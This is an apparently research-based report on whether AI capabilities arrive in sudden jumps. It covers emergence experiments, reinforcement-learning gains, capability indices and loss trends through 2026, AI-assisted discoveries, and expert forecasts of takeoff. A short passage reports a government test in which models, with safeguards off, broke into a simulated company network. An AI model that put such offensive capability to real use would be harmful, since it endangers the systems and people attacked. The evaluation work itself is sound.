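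They then tried something closer to a working language model, erasing the last part of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and retraining it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, only some runs of the 500-million-parameter version learned to answer in the required format. All 80 runs of a version three times as large learned it. Answering with a valid letter is a modest ability, but the result suggests that part of the sudden rise on MMLU comes from learning how to take the test. This can't explain the whole rise, because Du and colleagues found steady improvement on a reading test with the same format.

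In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when it suddenly gains an ability. They used the public Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all the models with 160 million parameters or more did, at times that varied with the seed. The ability appeared when the model acquired certain attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on for each prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those patterns into a version saved just before the ability appeared, that version could do most of what the later one could.

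This is the best laboratory example of a single missing component holding back an ability. The rest of the network was already good enough, so the ability appeared as soon as that component was in place. But the component was missing for only part of one training run, and ordinary training produced it without anyone having a new idea.

### Skills that reinforcement learning lifts from near zero

Reinforcement learning can produce even steeper gains, because a model has to succeed at least once before it can learn from success. In the usual method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

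In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on puzzles about sorting robots from an old browser game. They rewrote the puzzles in a new programming notation that the model could not have seen. On one family of puzzles, the model failed all 128 attempts, and rewarding only complete solutions produced no improvement. They therefore began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more training steps, then abruptly learned to solve nearly all of them.

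Whether a model makes a sudden gain can depend on luck. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a text game in which a key usually opens a chest but in some cases never will, so the player should try the other tool after a few failures. They trained models on millions of games in which players rarely switched in time, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to switch, using nine such rules. The models learned none of the rules in 138 of 210 runs, all nine in 53, and some of them in 19.

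They could estimate the odds before training. What counted was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and a group has N attempts, then

expected successful groups = number of groups × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

With about 35 such groups, a run had a 50% chance of learning the skill. The table applies this to 6,400 groups of 16 attempts, on the simplifying assumption that every problem is equally hard.

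| Success rate before training | Expected successful groups | Chance that the run learns the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | About 10% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 34 | About 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 102 | More than 90% |

All three models would probably score zero on an ordinary 100-question test, yet one will almost certainly master the skill and another almost certainly won't. More training can make up for a low starting rate. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave 20 runs four or eight times the usual training budget, 15 learned a skill that no run had learned before. Their largest model had only 85 million parameters, and the figure of 35 is specific to their game and training method.

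Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. A common test compares how many problems a model can solve in one attempt and in many. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a model with 14 billion parameters raised its success rate on the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it could solve within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The model seems to have become more reliable but able to solve a narrower range of problems. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite in a controlled setting, where a trained model reliably solved, within 16 attempts, kinds of problems that the original model had failed to solve in 1,024. *KARL* (2026) reports that a larger model trained to search for information did better with two attempts after training than with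 16 before.

These results can all be right, since they involve different tasks and rewards. On balance, they suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable, at least where the grading gives it something to learn from. A developer who tests a model only before reinforcement learning may badly underestimate what it can do afterwards. Those earlier tests are still informative, because *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models that solved more problems in repeated attempts before reinforcement learning generally solved more after it.

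### Predicting an ability before it appears

If sudden gains have hidden causes, measuring those causes should give some warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on a skill called induction. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, a model with this skill will continue a later "Ada" with "Lovelace". A model must first learn to attend to the word before the current one. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. The order in which they learned to attend to the previous word predicted almost perfectly the order in which they acquired induction. The warning typically came about 15% of the training run before induction appeared.

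Howe then designed an artificial language in which the first part of the mechanism was useful by itself but the full skill could not develop. The simple warning sign now gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter sign that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none. This approach works only for skills whose components researchers already understand, and Howe does not claim it is ready for leading models.

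Another approach makes the test easier until weak models can score on it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gave models varying amounts of help with each question and found that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. The method used models trained with at most 10^20 calculations to predict how a model with a thousand times as much compute would score on math word problems. The larger model scored 25.9%, within 3 percentage points of the forecast. The standard method's forecast, based on the same small models, was 13 points too low. Across three tests, including much harder ones, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

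Training small models directly on a task can also make an ability appear earlier. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes attempts to use this shift to estimate when larger models will acquire the ability without special training. All these methods require someone to name the ability and write a test for it beforehand, so they offer little protection against an ability that nobody thought to look for.

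### From one training run to the whole field

Researchers can use controlled experiments to show that a particular gain was real, find its cause and sometimes predict its timing. The implications for AI as a whole are less clear, partly because these experiments track progress over training steps rather than years. A skill that appears over a few hundred steps looks sudden to a researcher watching the run, but it advances the field only if no other model already has it.

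The number of developers also matters. Suppose models of a certain size have a 10% chance of acquiring some skill. If ten companies each train one, and their results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one model will have it. The skill will then usually first appear in a smaller model than a typical run would need. Zhao and colleagues found that successful runs of smaller models scored lower, so this first version would also tend to be weak, as Christiano expected. But companies use similar methods and data, so their successes and failures may coincide more than this calculation assumes.

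Above all, the experiments mostly keep the learning method fixed, whereas Byrnes expects the leap to come from a new one. Baherwani and colleagues did try MLP-Mixer, an alternative to the transformer that has no attention mechanism, and it learned the pattern behind one artificial task about ten times as well as a transformer. They saw this advantage only on that task, and it is hard to know from small networks whether a new method would keep such a lead at full size.

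## Measured progress of leading AI models, 2022 to 2026

The record of leading AI models is the most direct evidence of whether a jump has already happened, but it is poor evidence about causes because companies change the models' size, data and training methods all at once. Three graded measures cover most of the period since 2022: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests; METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks a model can complete; and pretraining loss.

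### How the scores work

Most tests are useful for only a year or two, because they are too hard for one generation of models and too easy for a later one. The ECI joins them into one scale by assuming that each test has a difficulty and each model an ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, a model two units better scores 88%, and one four units better scores 98%. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the scores it has collected, much as a chess federation calculates ratings from game results. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

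For the time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. If a task takes a person t hours, then

chance that the model succeeds = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where h is the model's time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, discusses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its successor, Opus 4.6, at 14 hours for a 50% success rate but only one hour for 80%. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.53. On that curve, Opus 4.6 would complete 37% of tasks that take a person 40 hours, but it would also fail about one in nine tasks that take 15 minutes. A horizon of 14 hours is therefore a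 long way from being able to replace someone for 14 hours.

Epoch AI's highest reported ECI score by the autumn of 2026 was 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. METR updated its time horizons in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who wrote the update, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, because the longest task in the older version of METR's test took people 30 hours, too short to tell the newest models apart.

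### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's study of April 2026 is the most careful attempt to find out whether progress has sped up. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure it compared eight curves:

| Curve | What it assumes about the pace of progress |
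|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning models and for others | A step in level and a new constant pace |
| Line with at most one bend | A new constant pace without a step |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises at a rate that the data determine |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
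| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

A flexible curve can pass close to every known point and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore first fitted each curve to only the earliest four or five results and checked its predictions for the next six months. It then added the remaining results one at a time, repeating the fit and the check after each. To test whether each winning curve depended on particular results, it repeated the comparison with individual results left out.

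The pair of lines gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML, though small changes in the data could have put several steepening curves first. Epoch AI also cautions against attributing all of the improvement to reasoning, because within a few months companies had started using far more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis in September 2026 for the ECI alone. The best score rose by 6 points a year until the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points a year after that.

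| Model | Released | ECI | Epoch AI's line for that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 123 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 160 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165 to 166 |

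The step in September 2024 was small by historical standards. The new trend line started about 4.7 points above the old one, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The faster pace since then has mattered more. By June 2026 the best model was about 19 points above the old line, or nearly three years ahead of it.

Since then, every record-setting model has been within about two months' progress of the new line. Some of that closeness comes from fitting the line to those same models. GPT-6 Astra is a better test because Epoch AI fitted the line only to models released up to June 2026, and the new model still landed on it.

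The speed-up may not apply to all kinds of tasks. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into task lengths and again finds that a single curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026, but it uses largely the same evidence.

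Most tests in the other measures involve programming or mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answer. METR's November update added tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If one weakness is holding AI back, judgment is a more plausible candidate in late 2026 than planning.

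### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining loss showed almost no sign of the 2024 speed-up. GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, but Epoch AI's September table lists their ECI scores as 129 and 147, a slightly smaller gap than in the figures Lorica quoted. By either pair of scores, o3 arrived about two years earlier than the old ECI trend would have predicted.

In February 2026, Cotra and Denain found that the loss had begun to fall about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. They fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models released since GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI had tested on the same held-out sample of its own code. A model that typically gave the right token a probability of 0.60 would reach 0.61 after a year at the old rate and 0.70 at the new one. Cotra and Denain left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, and Mowshowitz notes on Don't Worry About the Vase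 that its loss is lower still.

The usual scaling laws predict that progress, measured as the yearly fall in loss, will slow rather than accelerate. Under a power law, when compute grows at a steady rate, each year removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss.

Some of the contrast could come from how OpenAI measured its models. Mowshowitz mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a passage has 100 tokens and an average loss of 0.50 per token, its total loss is 50. A new tokenizer that splits the same passage into 95 tokens would raise the average to 0.526, even if the model predicted the text equally well. That increase would hide more than a year of progress at the old rate. Unless OpenAI corrected for it, the change could make the slow years look slower than they were, but it came too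 early to explain the fall in 2026. The researcher Toby Ord worries more generally that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve alongside OpenAI's on December 4, 2026. Loss has fallen over time at both companies. The companies use different data and tokenizers, so comparing the heights of their loss curves is meaningless, and each curve is useful mainly for following one company's progress.

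A smooth loss curve would not show which abilities to expect. In response to OpenAI's chart, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted what models would be able to do at each level of loss.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

The simplest explanation is gw's, that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining, which had left it with room to train larger models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model known internally as Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. The timing fits this explanation, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, and the next big improvement came about five or six months after Spud.

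If catching up fully explains OpenAI's recent speedup, its average over the entire record is the best guide to its normal pace. The loss fell by about 0.19 from late 2022 to November 2026, or a little under 0.05 a year, which is twice the rate of the slow years and a third of the recent rate. Under this explanation, the loss should start falling more slowly in 2027, as the company runs out of delayed improvements.

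A new method could produce the same curve. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its training to rule one out, and two years of research presumably produced some new ideas. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. On such a chart, a company's losses would drop below its old curve if its methods had improved, but not if it had only used more compute.

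AI-assisted research is the explanation with the largest implications, because it could be the start of an intelligence explosion. But the best estimates of its effect are too small to account for a sevenfold change. Anthropic's researchers said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Todd thinks such surveys exaggerate, and cites an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Since AI progress also needs compute, he calculates that this would speed it up only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic expected even a fourfold gain in productivity to less than double the pace. A simple rule fits both figures:

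speed-up in progress = (gain in researchers' productivity)^0.4

By this rule, researchers would have to become about 130 times as productive to make progress seven times as fast. The rule is crude, and nobody has tested it anywhere near that range, but the gap is very large.

More direct measurements also suggest moderate gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. By the same rule, that would increase the overall pace of progress by about a quarter. The study was a pilot with one easily measured task, whereas research also includes deciding what to work on.

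Timing is another problem for this explanation. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months to appear in a finished model. If so, any AI help that contributed to the change in February would have come mostly from the weaker models of 2025.

Anthropic's recent acceleration is harder to explain as catching up. METR, which saw the company's internal data, was confident that the acceleration did not come from compute growing faster than before. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year or more after OpenAI did. Growth in OpenAI's ECI scores had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be a plausible cause. If this is right, one new method sped up each company in turn, and AI-assisted research may have added relatively little so far.

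On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates put it roughly on Epoch AI's trend. Todd thought the most likely causes of the faster progress were luck or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large.

Catching up, with some help from AI, seems the best explanation for OpenAI's unusually fast gains. The gains also give limited support to Byrnes's argument about hardware, since they came once OpenAI combined ideas and compute that had accumulated separately. However, they came over several models rather than in one leap.

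### What people have discovered with AI

Discoveries are a useful check on test scores because companies cannot train a model on answers that nobody knows. METR's survey *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for changes in the pace of discovery in public records up to August 2026. The clearest change was in security vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker might exploit.

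| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

AI's role is clearest for OpenSSL, where METR confirmed that AI had found at least 18 of the 39 flaws. Only 11% of the Firefox reports show any sign of AI use. Dangerous flaws increased less than flaws overall. In the first half of 2026, known vulnerabilities grew by 45% over the previous six months, but those that attackers had exploited grew by only 10%.

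Mathematics also seemed to speed up, though METR found this hard to measure. Mathematicians submitted almost twice as many combinatorics papers in July as in January, but the number of papers doesn't measure their value. A stricter test counts solutions to problems on well-known lists that predate the models. AI helped settle three of these problems in the first part of 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial transformation can be reversed. Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to it in three or more dimensions.

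Later results greatly strengthen the case that progress in mathematics has accelerated. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher's supervision. In early November, an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. The same month, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis.

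Byrnes had compared his undiscovered learning algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis. Work on that problem alone gave no clear sign that a proof was near, but AI models had passed harder and harder mathematics tests for more than a year and then begun to settle lesser conjectures. Someone following those results could not have predicted the month of the proof, but would have had good reason to expect models to start solving famous problems. The proof also makes Byrnes's view that today's kind of AI will remain an ordinary research aid harder to defend.

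Algorithms were the exception, as METR examined seven long records, including those for Stockfish and nanoGPT, and found no clear acceleration in any. One of the seven covers the company Gurobi's software for scheduling and similar planning problems. Its last four yearly versions were faster than their predecessors by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. In another, a race to train a small image-recognition program, an AI system set a speed record 23% faster than the previous one, but improvements of that size had happened before.

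This is surprising, because algorithms are easy to test automatically, and small-scale demonstrations of AI improving them have looked impressive. METR suggests that people may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities than on improving algorithms, that the remaining improvements may be harder for language models, or that laboratories may keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy is plausible because better training algorithms are valuable to companies that sell AI. Until these companies publish more, the public record is weak evidence for or against a feedback loop inside them.

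### Tests that went from failure to near-perfect scores

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem no AI had solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

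The formula behind the ECI shows how steady progress could produce such a rise. Suppose that ability increased by the same amount every month, just enough to go from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months:

| Months after July 2025 | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 3.5 | −1.3 | 22% |
| 7 | +0.4 | 59% |
| 10.5 | +2.0 | 89% |
| 14 | +3.7 | 97.6% |

Even if ability improved at a constant pace, about 72% of the increase in the score would come in the middle seven months. The ECI itself rose from about 147.5 to 166 over these 14 months, or about 16 points a year, only slightly faster than the trend of 14.

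On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an even sharper contrast between models on its hardest test, in which an AI must break into a simulated company network without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access at the start.

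Yet GPT-5.6 Sol has an ECI score of 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166, a gap of three or four months' progress. A break-in requires many steps to go right, so a modest gain in reliability can greatly raise the chance of success. If a break-in takes 50 steps and any failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in about 95 of 100. Real attackers can often recover from a mistake, which would make the change less abrupt.

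However, the ECI is a broad index, and hacking skill may have risen faster. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so its ability may exceed what the test can measure. Results from the same release were less dramatic on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it needed only about half as much time per task.

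Easier tests provided some warning. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended network. Anyone preparing for AI that could break into well-protected companies had several months between the two results, which is not much time to replace a company's security systems.

### Scales without natural units

These comparisons all depend on what counts as an equal amount of progress, and no scale of general ability has natural units. Measured in hours of work, the time horizon grew by about nine hours from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, almost twice as much as all earlier AI research had added, which looks like a jump. The same increase looks like part of a fast but regular trend when measured in doublings, because it was about one and a half doublings in a long series.

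The ECI has a less obvious version of this problem. A move from 130 to 140 equals a move from 150 to 160 only because of the formula Epoch AI chose, and another reasonable formula would stretch some parts of the scale more than others. Researchers also released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning around 2024, just as companies began to train for those skills, which may have exaggerated the acceleration on the ECI. METR's time horizon also combines short, simple tasks with longer, harder ones, so its agreement with the ECI may partly reflect a shared flaw.

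Revenue has natural units, and Todd prefers it to any test because it is difficult to fake. He estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined revenue can accelerate even if no company grows faster than before. If one company earns $90 million and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic roughly fit this pattern, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

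Another way around the problem is to ask how long a record-setting model stays ahead of every other company's. This depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale makes no difference. Epoch AI's table gives these leads:

| Model | First match from another company | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus | 11.5 months |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |
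| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 months |

GPT-4 stands out more than the first reasoning models do, even though the ECI began to rise faster only after the reasoning models appeared. None of these leads lasted a full year, whereas a discovery that put one company years ahead would produce a much longer lead unless rivals copied it quickly. However, the table covers only models that outsiders could test, and a company that made such a discovery might keep its best model private.

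## What experts and forecasters predicted, and how it turned out

Forecasts can show whether specialists expect a jump. Once a predicted date has passed, they also show whether the errors look like jumps that nobody expected.

### What researchers expect after machines overtake people

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led three surveys of AI researchers with nearly identical questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which drew responses from 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 21% of those contacted. The second followed in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which was conducted in late 2023 and drew responses from 2,778 people who had published at six venues, 15% of those contacted.

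The surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than AGI. They then ask how fast things would move once such machines exist. These are the median answers:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
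| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the intelligence-explosion argument is broadly right | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

The last question is about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. At ten times the old pace, progress would gain nine years on its trend every year, so it would be ten years ahead after about 13 months. The median researcher thinks this is about as likely as not, but doubts that it would happen quickly. In 2016, 29% of respondents called the argument likely or quite likely, and half called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

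These answers are weaker evidence about jumps than they seem. The questions cover only the period after machines beat people at everything, and by then AI could have been doing most AI research for years. Someone who expects the fastest progress before that point might give a low number. The surveys also don't ask whether AGI depends on an undiscovered idea. In the closest question, respondents estimated how much progress the field would have lost over the previous decade with half as much of each input. They thought slower falls in the cost of computing would have hurt most, and less research effort or less progress in algorithms would have hurt least, though every input mattered. People who credited a few ideas with most of the progress would have answered differently, but the question concerns the methods of that decade, not an undiscovered one.

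The respondents also seem not to have thought hard about dates. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation in 2116. Their answers pointed to a date 17 years away when they were asked for the year at which the chance reaches 50%, but 34 years away when they were asked for the chance by certain years. In 2016, North American researchers expected machines to do every task within 74 years, but expected automating the job of AI researcher to take about 124.

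METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a much smaller study with a more exact question. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters", who have excellent records of forecasting on general questions. Each participant estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a new model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

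The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. Six years of progress in two would put the field four years ahead of its trend, so even this outcome would be an acceleration, not a ten-year jump. The medians are rough because there were only 18 participants, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude on other questions.

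### Forecasts that have come due

Respondents to the 2016 survey also predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Some are now easy to check, but the exact wording matters. The Go milestone, for example, requires a program to beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played, which for Lee Sedol was perhaps 50,000. Beating a champion is not enough, because AlphaGo had already beaten Lee two months before the survey.

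In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted events and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled. On four questions about AI's results in mathematics and other tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Participants were too optimistic, however, about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024. It cost $7.50.

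Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks the predictions that 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, made for 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they are not a typical group. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that most forecasts from a standing panel that includes AI experts predict far less progress than AI company leaders, who warn that superintelligence is near.

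The table also includes the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky that came out of their 2021 dialogues. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The bet was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Poker good enough to win the World Series (2016 survey) | About 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, though not in a tournament |
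| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time (2016 survey) | About 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 but didn't show it could beat the best |
| Go with no more practice than a person (2016 survey) | About 2034 | Not yet due; AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest (2016 survey) | About 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems; the best student had scored 90 |
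| Olympiad gold by 2025 (persuasion tournament) | Superforecasters 2.3%, specialists 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (the bet) | Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky at least 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
| The olympiad's hardest problem by 2025 (the bet) | Christiano 4% | AI failed to solve it in 2025 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 (2025 survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software, at the end of 2025 (2025 survey) | 88% | 80.9% |
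| Cybench, a test of hacking skills, at the end of 2025 (2025 survey) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 (2025 survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of the large forecasting errors were in mathematics, and all of them underestimated progress. Results in other areas were mixed. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but Grace and colleagues still listed this as a future milestone in 2023. Forecasts for one year ahead were much more accurate than longer-range ones, particularly where a graded score already existed.

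### How the two sides read the olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought they could learn something from the olympiad, but not very much. One way to score such a bet is to compare the chances the two men gave to what happened:

gold medal: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favor

no gold medal: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits in Christiano's favor

On this scoring, someone who had trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A commenter thought this conclusion was far too strong for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

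In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold. Christiano accepted that AI had succeeded, and a public betting market on the question settled in Yudkowsky's favor that December. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the result less than clear-cut, since Christiano had mostly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, which neither model solved.

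Christiano had said in advance how the result would change his view. A gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a "hard takeoff", meaning a very abrupt one, from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradual scaling. He would raise it by less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. He did not think the bet tested trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extend. Nor did he think it tested his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems. Yudkowsky pointed out that he himself had also named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. It could take decades to find out whether those events happen.

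### Early arrivals without a jump

A milestone can arrive early without a jump in progress if forecasters underestimate a steady pace, and the longer the forecast, the larger the error. In 2016, researchers expected the Putnam milestone to take about 34 years, but it took about nine and a half. Steady progress at 3.6 times the expected pace would have produced the same 24-year error.

Telling a forecasting error from a real change in progress requires a graded score behind the pass mark. An analyst can draw the score's trend using only results from before the event, then check where the event falls. If it falls on the trend line, the forecasters failed to extend the trend or misjudged how high the pass mark was. If it falls well above the line, progress did change, and later results show whether it was a single step or a lasting acceleration.

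For the olympiad medal, problem difficulty can serve as the graded score. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is what he calls brutal. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that AI solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and its AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, so the same models might well have missed gold on a more typical set.

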